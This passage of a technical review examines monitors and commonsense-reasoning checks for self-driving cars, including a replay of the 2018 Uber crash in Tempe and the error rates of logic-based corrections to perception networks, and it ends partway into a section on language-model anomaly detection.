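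The yes-or-no verdict is another limitation because, like the one-word answer in Runwal and colleagues' design, it doesn't indicate severity. Gilpin writes that reasonableness should be a score, and began experimenting with GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how close two words are. But closeness is a doubtful substitute for physical possibility. "Mailbox" and "street" probably appear together often, so a walking mailbox might get a high score for reasonableness.

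### Turning repeated errors into rules

Writing and maintaining rules by hand takes a lot of time, so Gilpin also tried to make the monitor learn new ones from its own error log. Chen (2019) built the test vehicle, a radio-controlled car carrying a camera, a laser scanner and a computer. Red, yellow and green traffic cones, set four feet apart in a laboratory basement, represented a traffic light's changing colours. The monitor's rules allowed green to change to yellow, yellow to red, and red to green. If the car passed a green cone and then a red one, the log recorded "ERROR red appeared after green".

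After each drive, a separate program read the log and decided whether an error should remain an error or become a new rule. It used two tests:

1. The same error had to appear more than once.
2. The wording of the error message had to be neutral or positive, according to a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −5 to 5. Gilpin's idea was that a negative message would indicate danger.

If an error passed both tests, the program searched the message for a linking word such as "before", "after" or "because". It used the text on either side to build a triple, in this case (red, after, green), and wrote an AIR rule under which this order complied with a "learned policy". The monitor could then accept a light that went straight from green to red.

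The car drove through 15 sequences of cones three times each, for 45 runs in all. Five sequences were normal, five contained errors that were meant to remain errors, and five contained repeated errors that were meant to become rules. The program made new rules only for the repeated errors, as Gilpin had intended.

Traffic lights follow different patterns in different places, so a program that can adjust to local conditions would be useful. But the experiment included only repeated errors that the car ought to accept. It did not test the dangerous case, a repeated error that the car ought to keep rejecting. For example, Gilpin says that a car that often sees emergency vehicles drive through red lights should not conclude that it may do the same.

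The sentiment test would not prevent this. In Gilpin's own examples, "I saw a car run a red light" scores 0, which counts as neutral. The scores can even have the wrong sign. "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" scores 3, and the same sentence with "bad" instead of "good" scores −3, apparently because the program reacts to single words and ignores the "nothing". The sentence about running a red light would fail to become a rule only because it contains no linking word, and "The car went after the light turned red" does contain one.

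The method also mixes up expectations about the world with permissions, and its learned rules label both simply as compliant. Repeated observation is good evidence for an expectation, for example that red can follow green. But it can't establish that a car is allowed to drive through a red light, because the other drivers may all be breaking the law.

Repetition can also be a symptom of a fault, because a broken sensor tends to keep producing the same error. If the camera's colour settings drifted and it stopped recognising yellow, the log would show red directly after green at every normal traffic light. The error would easily pass the repetition test, and the new rule would silence the alarm that could have revealed the fault. Livingstone avoided a similar mistake on Deep Space 1 because its model treated sensors as parts that could fail, but the rule learner uses only the text of the error.

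Gilpin concludes that on a real vehicle, a person would have to verify the rules. They would need the camera images as well as the log, because the log entry for a missed yellow light is identical to the entry for a light that really changes directly from green to red.

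## Components that disagree: the 2018 Uber crash replayed

A monitor on a single component can reject that component's output, but it can't determine what a car should do when two components disagree. Gilpin's thesis proposes a system for resolving such conflicts and tests it on a simulation of the 2018 Uber crash.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of what the car's software recorded.

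### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which uses lasers to measure the distance to objects. Its software combined data from all three to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, the software generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

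| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
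| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. One position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated Herzberg as standing still, although she was walking across the road. When a label lasted a little longer, the software applied the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last second and a half.

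The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and a brief pedestrian label would not have helped. Uber's engineers had not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so the software could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, this maneuver was no longer possible.

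### Braking that came too late

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, defined as a situation that needed a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt increase in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was also supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the wait began.

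If the hazard remained after the wait, the car would brake hard only when that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, which was a real risk for a system still in development. The rule against braking merely to soften an impact reduced the harm from false alarms, but it made real emergencies worse.

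Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Uber also let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration, but it had only 1.2 seconds left. It would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, so the software needed to recognise the danger earlier.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because Volvo had not designed the brake unit to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

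Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got a broadly similar result on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

### The operator as monitor

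With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking restricted, the operator was the main safeguard. In monitoring terms, she was the monitor and her response was the fallback. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

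The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator.

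People are generally poor at this kind of monitoring, and the NTSB cites research showing that they become worse at noticing a machine's failures when failures are rare. That is a good argument for an automatic monitor, but the monitor must not depend on the operator to catch its mistakes.

Gilpin's thesis instead calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause. The changing labels contributed, but the evidence doesn't support a single technical cause. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says a company-wide safety management system would have addressed all the issues that made the road tests risky.

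### Three monitors and a synthesizer

Gilpin's system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), puts a reasonableness monitor on each component and uses a program called the explanation synthesizer to resolve conflicts between components. Gilpin based the design on human committees, whose members check one another's work and answer to a supervisor.

For the Uber case, ADE has three components: vision, lidar and vehicle control, which covers the brakes, steering and power. It works in three steps:

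1. A program translates each component's output into simple descriptions in a shared vocabulary. A cloud of lidar points might become "large moving object", and a log of wheel speeds "moving fast, straight ahead".
2. Each monitor checks its component's description against commonsense or driving rules, and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. The synthesizer compares the reasons with a ranked list of priorities and decides which components to trust.

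An "unreasonable" verdict is supposed to reduce a component's influence without eliminating it. If the vision system keeps changing its label for an object, its labels are unreliable, but it has still detected something in the road, and the synthesizer can use that detection.

In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin ranks passenger safety first, followed by passengers' sense of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. Such a ranking could resolve a conflict between a smooth ride and a necessary stop. But Gilpin used only the rules for passenger safety in the tests, so the tests don't show how well the ranking works.

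The list also leaves out people outside the car. Under these rules, a pedestrian matters only as an object that might endanger the passengers. In Tempe, the only person in the car was unhurt. Gilpin acknowledges that engineers have to set the priorities by hand and that deciding which people and things outside the car to include raises ethical problems.

### The rules for safety and threats

The first rule says that a passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction from one moment to the next and there is no threatening object at either moment. A threat is an object that is moving, near the car and large. If s is one state of the car and its surroundings, t is the next state, and v is a rough description of the car's velocity, then the rules are:

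moving(car, v, s) ∧ next(s, t) ∧ moving(car, v, t) ∧ ¬∃x [threat(x, s) ∨ threat(x, t)] ⇒ safe(passenger)

threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, car, s) ∧ large(x, s)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬∃x means "there is no object x such that". The synthesizer works backwards from the conclusion. To show that the passenger is safe, it has to show that the car's velocity is steady and that every object fails at least one of the three conditions for a threat.

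### The replay

Uber's crash data were not publicly available, so Gilpin and colleagues recreated the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran it three times to check that the results were consistent. They then analysed the logs with ADE. The monitors reached these verdicts for a point about six seconds before impact:

| Component | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
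| Vision | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place | Unreasonable | Discount this component |
| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Vehicle control | Fast and straight ahead for the last 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The vision monitor found no commonsense facts connecting the three labels, except that the objects could be in the same location. This is weaker evidence of an error than it may seem, because a bicycle is a kind of vehicle in ordinary language and an unknown object could be either. The label also kept changing, which is stronger evidence of an error.

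The more important conflict is between lidar and vehicle control. Both monitors returned "reasonable", but the lidar monitor recommended avoiding an object and the vehicle control monitor recommended carrying on. A monitor on a single component would miss this kind of system failure, because driving straight ahead is reasonable unless an object is in the way.

The synthesizer then applied the threat rule. The object detected by lidar was moving, near and large, so it counted as a threat, and the passenger-safety rule failed. The synthesizer relied on lidar over vision and output the conclusion "The best option is to veer and slow down." It also reported that the car was travelling too fast to stop suddenly.

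The advice to slow down was right, but the reason was poor. The real car was about 350 feet, or 107 metres, from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, and it was travelling at 19.8 metres per second. The steady deceleration needed to stop within that distance is

v² / 2d = 19.8² / (2 × 107) ≈ 1.8 m/s²

This is about a quarter of the maximum Uber allowed, so the car could have stopped without braking suddenly. The mistake probably comes from ADE's driving rule that a fast-moving vehicle should not stop suddenly. The rule doesn't account for how much room the car has.

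"Veer" is also incomplete advice, because the safe direction depends on where the pedestrian is going. Herzberg was crossing from left to right, so a late swerve to the right could have kept the car in her path. Uber's software had planned to pass her on that side. The safety and threat rules describe only the present situation and give the synthesizer no way to compare a swerve to the left with one to the right.

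### Where the rules break down

ADE's advice also violates its own safety rule, which requires the car to keep the same velocity. Because velocity is described only roughly, a slight change of speed might not break the rule if the car still counted as "fast". But braking from fast to slow or turning away would break it, even when that was the only way to avoid a collision.

The rule gives sufficient conditions for safety, so failing to meet them doesn't prove danger. A braking car might be safe for some other reason. But the synthesizer has no other rule for showing that the passenger is safe, so it treats the failure as a violation. When there is a threat, braking and continuing both fail the rule, so the synthesizer can't use it to choose between them.

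The threat rule has the opposite problem with stationary objects. A car driving at a steady 45 mph towards a concrete wall, a broken-down lorry or a person standing still in the road would pass both rules, as long as nothing large was moving nearby.

This gap could have mattered in Tempe. Uber's lidar software couldn't determine Herzberg's speed when it first detected her, and each time it changed her label, except the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If ADE had relied on those predictions, it would have judged that she wasn't moving and therefore wasn't a threat. It could have avoided this mistake by calculating her movement directly from successive lidar scans.

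The rule would class much ordinary traffic as threatening, such as a lorry driving safely in the next lane, which is large, moving and near. To raise the alarm six seconds before the crash, ADE would have had to count an object more than 300 feet away as "near", and a busy road might have dozens of large moving objects within that distance.

A better rule would use the closing speed, which is how fast the gap between the car and the object is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to a collision if neither changes course. A wall 107 metres ahead of a car travelling at 19.8 metres per second is 5.4 seconds away, while a lorry keeping pace in the next lane isn't getting closer. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the monitor would also have to predict whether the two paths will meet.

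Gilpin suggests a related improvement for cases in which several actions seem reasonable. The system could simulate what would happen after each one and choose the action with the "least bad" result. It could then also judge braking by its consequences, although the simulation would need good predictions of how other people will move.

### Altering half the objects in nuScenes

One crash isn't enough to measure how often ADE is right, so Gilpin also tested it on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore in which people had labelled the objects and drawn boxes around them. Because the published labels contained no useful errors, Gilpin added some by randomly altering half the objects in each frame.

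Gilpin gave some objects the wrong label and others the wrong size, adding a random amount between zero and two standard deviations to their dimensions. Gilpin kept the changes small because almost any check would detect a car more than 20 metres wide. Since the range started at zero, the errors never made objects smaller.

Gilpin tested three settings on a small version of nuScenes with 18,538 labelled objects and averaged the results of 10 random runs. In the first, ADE had no synthesizer and reported every error that any monitor found. In the second, it always preferred one arbitrarily chosen component. In the third, it used the safety priority, which made it more likely to mark threatening objects as errors.

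| Setting | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One component always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority cut the share of wrong verdicts from 14.4% to 6.5%, reducing both false positives and false negatives. Always preferring one component slightly increased false positives, so Gilpin's statement in a conference poster that the synthesizer reduced both kinds of error does not apply to that method.

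Each row adds up to 100%, so the last two columns are shares of all objects. Half the objects were altered, so a false negative share of 1.7% means ADE missed about 3.4% of the errors, for a recall of 96.6%. Likewise, it wrongly flagged about 9.6% of the unaltered objects, for a specificity of 90.4%.

Errors would be much rarer on a working car. If 1 object in 10,000 had an error, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. One of Gilpin's sample frames contains 69 labelled objects. At the same false-positive rate, an unaltered frame of that size would produce six or seven false alarms on average. ADE raised none in that frame before the alterations, so the rate may vary a lot between frames.

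The errors were also artificial. Gilpin looked for a trained vision model whose real errors on nuScenes could serve as test cases, but didn't find one. Gilpin altered each frame separately, because errors lasting several frames would have required the program to track objects over time. But in Tempe the main sign of trouble was a label that kept changing, so the nuScenes test provides little evidence of whether ADE can detect that kind of failure.

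Random changes are also independent of one another, whereas a single cause, such as darkness, may produce real errors in several components at once.

### A pedestrian labelled as a traffic cone

One of Gilpin's examples shows how a correct verdict can lead to a dangerous response. Gilpin changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and ADE correctly rejected it because the object was too tall. But ADE's explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which is where the pedestrian was.

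ADE rejected the label because of the object's height, so it had good evidence of something tall beside the car, even though the label was wrong. A safer response would discard the label, keep the position and size, and treat the object as unknown. Gilpin says this should happen when a component is discounted, but following the message would mean ignoring this object and others on the same side.

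This case would still count as a success in the test, because the scores measure only whether ADE detected the altered object, not whether its response would make the car safer. A monitor with 100% recall could still cause a crash if it ignored everything near each error it found.

### What the replay can show about the real crash

Gilpin based the replay on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which warned that investigators might correct its information. According to Fortune's coverage of the report's release on 24 May (2018), the car's label for Herzberg changed from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. The report attributed these labels to the car's software without naming a sensor. Gilpin attributed them to the vision system and attributed the steady, reliable detection to lidar.

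Later evidence does not match the conflict that ADE resolved, which was between an unreliable camera and a reliable lidar. The timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the first label to radar and the changing labels that followed to lidar. Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

With the roles corrected, the lidar monitor might have judged its own component unreasonable and discounted it. Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed, so it could have provided other evidence, but Gilpin's model doesn't include radar. The raw lidar scans might also have shown a steady moving object while the software kept changing its label. Testing this would require the car's original sensor data.

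Gilpin also supplied much of the replay's evidence by hand. CARLA couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin edited the lidar data to make the detected object as long as a bicycle. Gilpin set the vision labels to switch between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object instead of taking them from a real vision system. The three consistent runs show that the program behaves predictably when it gets the same kind of input, but not that it would get this input on a real road.

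The replay also doesn't show whether ADE could have reached its verdict in time, because the team analysed the logs afterwards. The synthesizer wasn't connected to a car's brakes or steering either. The replay does show that ADE can combine reports from several components and produce a readable explanation of their conflict. Such an explanation could help engineers after an accident, and *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) describes ADE's explanations as a debugging language.

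Simpler changes might have prevented this crash. Uber later altered its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber and Volvo also found a way to run both braking systems together, by changing the radar frequency and agreeing when each system would have priority.

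These repairs address faults that investigators had already found. A general monitor would be more valuable if it could catch a fault nobody had anticipated. In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) asks whether self-explaining systems can help anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards. Testing this would require data from ordinary drives as well as crashes. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the logs of even a few hundred of those trips could show how often ADE would advise a car to veer when nothing was wrong.

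## Inferring a missed red light from how other cars behave

A monitor can also use the behaviour of other road users as evidence. If a car's camera software reports a green light, no commonsense rule about objects will reject the report, because green lights are common. But a human driver who sees a green light while a line of cars crosses from the side will doubt it. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, built a logic program that compares the output of a car's neural networks with the behaviour of nearby vehicles and changes the output if the two conflict.

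The team, at the University of Texas at Dallas, tested the program in the CARLA simulator on cases where the network misses a red light or fails to detect an obstacle.

### From camera images to a corrected label

The system works in five steps:

1. Neural networks process images from six cameras on the ego vehicle, meaning the car whose own system is under discussion. One network draws a map of the surroundings as seen from above, and another decides whether the car faces a red light. A third assigns each nearby vehicle one of six behaviours, such as changing lane to the left or going straight across an intersection. If two or more vehicles begin the same behaviour close together within 20 seconds, a clustering program records them as a group.
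2. Programmers supply rules about how drivers usually behave near traffic lights and obstacles. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes them as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language.
3. The logic program checks whether the group behaviour fits the objects that the networks reported, and identifies any rule that the combination violates.
4. It assumes that the behaviour is correct and works out which object report must be wrong.
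5. It changes that report, for example from "no red light" to "red light".

Unlike Livingstone, which could also blame a faulty sensor, the Dallas program always blames the reported object and never the reported behaviour.

### Two rules and their exceptions

The main traffic-light rule is that the ego vehicle's light is red if a group of vehicles is crossing the intersection in front of it. Kimbrell and colleagues consider it improbable that a whole group would run a red light, though one driver might. When nobody is crossing, another rule is that the light is red if the first vehicle in the ego vehicle's queue is standing still at the light.

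The obstacle rule is that if several vehicles leave a lane at about the same place, away from any intersection, something is blocking the lane. The rule can work even when a lorry hides the obstacle from the cameras.

The words "away from any intersection" are an exception to a default rule. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* gives a general form for such rules, in which *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) separates two ways of blocking the conclusion. Applied to a lane L, a simplified version of the obstacle rule looks like this:

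blocked(L) ← several_cars_leave(L), not abnormal(L), not ¬blocked(L)

abnormal(L) ← near_intersection(L)

The arrow means "if". The word "not" means the program has failed to prove a statement, while ¬ means the statement is false. So the program concludes that the lane is blocked if several cars have left it, unless it can prove that the case is abnormal or that the lane is clear.

An intersection is a weak exception. It stops the program from concluding that the lane is blocked, but it doesn't prove that the lane is clear. A strong exception would prove that it's clear, as a lidar scan of an empty lane might.

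If cars also leave the lane to take a motorway exit, a programmer can add one line that marks exits as abnormal, without changing the original rule. This matters because, as *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) points out, a commonsense rule may have hundreds or thousands of exceptions, which may be impossible to list in full in advance.

Exceptions can also hide real dangers. If a car breaks down just before a junction, the program will attribute the lane changes to the junction. The word "not" in a rule can cause the opposite error. If the networks miss an intersection, the program can't prove that there is one, so it may take ordinary turning traffic as a sign of an obstacle.

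### Earlier logic programs for driving

Kimbrell's group had previously used default rules to choose a car's actions. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) encodes 35 driving rules in answer-set programming, a form of logic programming that finds sets of conclusions consistent with given facts, defaults and exceptions. Under one rule, the car changes to the left lane to get around an obstacle, unless that lane is occupied. For each decision, the program prints the chain of rules that led to it.

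In one of those printed chains, the program concludes that the left lane is clear because it has no evidence of a bicycle, car or pedestrian there. It would conclude the same if the camera software had overlooked a cyclist. Kothawade and colleagues claim that the decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct, but getting correct inputs is the hard part. Their timing tests used hand-labelled scenes from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, so they didn't include mistakes by a vision network.

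AUTO-DISCERN contains a small reasonableness check. It uses the lower of the posted speed limit and a reasonable speed for the area, so a car in a city would not speed up to 85 if its camera misread a "35" sign as "85".

The newer program only corrects a few kinds of perception error and leaves the driving to the existing system, so its rules don't have to cover every situation on the road.

Answer-set programs can also keep track of road users that are no longer visible to the cameras. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) describes a program that does this. When a car disappears from view, the program looks for an event that would explain the disappearance. The car may have left the scene or gone behind another vehicle, or the detector may have missed it. Reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation in this way is called abduction. If the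 car is probably hidden, the program estimates where and when it will reappear, and can warn the control system.

On KITTI, abduction raised tracking accuracy for cars from 45.7% to 50.5%. It reduced the number of times the tracker confused one car with another from 1,097 to 165, but increased false detections from 785 to 1,311. A later version of the work, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), adds a test on crowds filmed from slightly above, where people rarely hide one another completely. Accuracy there improved by only 1.2 percentage points.

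The reasoning also slows down as the number of objects grows. In tests with artificial data, it took 31 milliseconds per frame with 10 objects, 62 with 20, and about 4 seconds with 100. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 80 metres in 4 seconds.

### Calling the logic only when the network is uncertain

Kimbrell and colleagues tried running their logic program on every frame and, to save computing time, only when a network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Other researchers similarly use a fast detector to trigger a slow language model. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) reverses the order for answering questions about driving scenes, using a logic program first and a neural model for the questions the program can't answer.

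The Dallas system measures two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, such as heavy rain that makes it hard to see which lamp is lit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when a network trained on roads and vehicles encounters a deer.

An ordinary classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so it can be very confident about a deer even if "deer" isn't one of its classes. The method that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* makes the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. With C classes, the formulas are:

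probability of class c = α_c / Σα

epistemic uncertainty = C / Σα

The network that maps the road has four classes: vehicle, drivable area, lane marking and other. Suppose it outputs 36 units of evidence that a pixel is drivable area and none for the other classes. The parameters are 1, 37, 1 and 1, which sum to 40, so the epistemic uncertainty is 4/40 = 0.1. For a pixel on a deer, it might output one unit of evidence for "vehicle" and none for the other classes. The parameters are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the uncertainty is 4/5 = 0.8. With no evidence, the uncertainty would be 4/4 = 1, the maximum.

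Kimbrell and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty as the negative of the highest class probability. If a pixel on the blurred edge of a car has 18 units of evidence for "vehicle" and 18 for "drivable area", its epistemic uncertainty is still only 0.1, because there is plenty of evidence. But its highest probability is 19/40, or 47.5%, compared with 92.5% for the plain road. The two measures overlap, because the deer pixel's highest probability is also low, at 40%.

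Kimbrell and colleagues print the formula for α without the added 1 that Sensoy and colleagues include. Without the 1, a pixel with no evidence would lead to division by zero.

The team used aleatoric uncertainty as the trigger for traffic lights and epistemic uncertainty for animals. For traffic lights, the threshold was a percentage of the average uncertainty over all the frames. A car on the road couldn't calculate that average because it wouldn't have recorded all the frames yet, so it would need a fixed threshold or a running average.

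A more basic weakness is that an uncertainty trigger can't catch high-confidence mistakes. If the network classifies a red light as green with high confidence, the logic program won't run, no matter how many cars are crossing.

### Results for traffic lights

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the system with the logic always on in four CARLA towns, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each. The table gives the accuracy of the network alone and of the hybrid, which combines the network with the logic. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, gives the accuracy of a program that gives the same answer in every frame, "red" or "not red", whichever is right more often.

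| Town | Other vehicles | Network alone | Hybrid | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47.9% | 95.5% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 76.3% | 83.9% | 76.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 24.5% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 50.7% | 84.2% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 100 | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 25.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 35.2% | 40.6% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 200 | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |

The 95.5% for Town 1 comes from Kimbrell's 2025 summary. The 2026 paper gives 85.5%, but that figure is inconsistent with the precision and recall the paper reports for the same recording.

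The hybrid was more accurate than the network in every recording. The largest gain was in Town 3 with 200 vehicles, from 25.7% to 81.3%, and the smallest was in Town 4 with 100, from 35.2% to 40.6%.

However, the network was a very weak baseline. It caught between 5% and 41% of the red lights, and it beat always giving the same answer in only one recording, by half a percentage point. Kimbrell attributes its poor results in Town 1 to bad weather that was missing from its training data. The large gains therefore show that the logic can compensate for a network that has largely failed, but not that it would help a good one.

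The hybrid's largest gain was in Town 3 with 200 vehicles, but about 81% of the frames there had a red light (last column), so always answering "red" would have been almost as accurate. The hybrid was still more useful because it correctly recognised 70% of the frames without a red light, whereas a car that always answered "red" would never move. In three of the other recordings, always answering "red" was more accurate than the hybrid.

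The logic also caused new errors. In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, recall for red lights rose from 5% to 63%, but specificity fell from 87% to 44%. The published figures imply that, of the 126 frames without a red light, the number wrongly classified as red rose from 16 to 70.

The logic looks much better on its own because Kimbrell and colleagues score it only on frames where its rules apply. They also leave out the first few frames after a light turns from red to green, when the other cars have not yet reacted. In Town 1 with 200 vehicles, the logic was right in every frame they scored, but the hybrid found only 16 of the 22 red lights. In the other six frames, the rules did not apply to the surrounding traffic.

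In a separate experiment, Kimbrell and colleagues added noise to the traffic-light network and ran the logic only when the network's uncertainty was high. Recall rose in all four recordings, most in Town 1, from 61% to 99%, and least in Town 5, from 79% to 94%. The noise made the network uncertain in many of the cases it got wrong, which suits a trigger based on uncertainty. They report that the logic ran on far fewer frames than when it was always on, but they don't give the number of frames or the time saved.

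### Stopped cars and unseen animals

For obstacles, the hybrid scored 100% in all four recordings with the logic always on, while the network alone detected between 23% and 93% of the obstructions. But every frame contained an obstruction, and every recording contained the group lane change that triggers the rule, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. The test shows that the rule fires when its conditions hold, but doesn't measure how often it would falsely report an obstacle on a clear road.

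The animal test was harder and more realistic, because only 6% or 7% of the frames had an animal in front of the car. The network had not seen animals in training and detected none. Calling the logic when epistemic uncertainty was high raised recall from 0 to 0.29 in Town 3 and 0.33 in Town 4, with no false alarms. Those figures match 2 of 7 animal frames in Town 3 and 2 of 6 in Town 4, so the system still missed 9 of the 13 animal frames.

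Accuracy hardly reflects those misses. In Town 3, it was 93% for the network that saw no animals and about 95% for the hybrid.

Kimbrell and colleagues blame the misses on the uncertainty estimates, which were too low in some frames to trigger the logic. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. The researchers tested an evidential version of the same road-mapping network on deer in CARLA. When the network had seen no animals in training, a random deer pixel had a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary pixel only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to 89% when the researchers used bears, horses, cows and elephants in training as examples of unfamiliar objects. This remedy is promising, but it depends on choosing examples that resemble the unfamiliar objects the car will meet.

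Researchers have also questioned the method itself. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that common versions train the network towards a fixed amount of uncertainty, regardless of how much data it has seen, whereas real epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. They argue that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which is how the Dallas team uses theirs. But in a benchmark on photographs, *probly* (2026) found evidential models among the worst at that task too.

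### When the other cars are wrong

The system depends on other drivers behaving sensibly, and a "group" can be as small as two cars. If two drivers run a red light one after the other, the system may infer that the ego vehicle's green light is red. If two cars change lanes to overtake a slow van, it could infer an obstacle that isn't there. Simulated drivers follow programmed rules, so a test in CARLA can't show how often real drivers would cause such errors.

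The program also needs other cars to react first. It can't help the first car to reach a fallen tree, or a car alone at a junction at night. Because it looks for groups within a 20-second period, some of its evidence may date from before the light changed.

These mistakes mostly make the car more cautious. The published figures imply that the hybrid produced at least as many false reds as the network in all 12 traffic-light recordings, so the logic added red-light detections but didn't reduce the number of false ones. An unnecessary stop at a green light can cause a rear-end collision, but driving through a red light is usually worse.

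The same reasoning is more dangerous when it removes a restriction. Kimbrell and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees what looks like a stop sign, notices that a group of cars ahead isn't stopping, and concludes that it probably isn't a stop sign. They did not test this case. If the sign is real and the other drivers are ignoring it, the ego vehicle would run it too. Gilpin's rule-learning program had a similar weakness, because it could learn that a violation was permitted if other drivers repeatedly committed it. A safer design would let the vehicle infer a red light or an obstacle from how other cars behave, but require independent evidence, such as a map or a closer camera image, before it disregards a stop sign.

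## Language models as judges of unusual road scenes

On 2 June 2021, a Tesla driver posted a video of the car's display showing a stream of traffic lights that seemed to fly towards the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*. The driver was behind a truck loaded with traffic lights that were switched off. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the car was doing more than 80 mph and never seemed to brake for the lights. Business Insider describes another Tesla that always stopped at the same spot for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

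The truck is a semantic anomaly because the car recognised the traffic lights correctly but treated them as working signals when they were cargo. The other vehicles weren't stopping, which was a clue, but a car alone behind the truck would have to interpret the scene without it.

### Turning the scene into text

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, gave this job to a language model. Twice a second, their monitor went through four steps:

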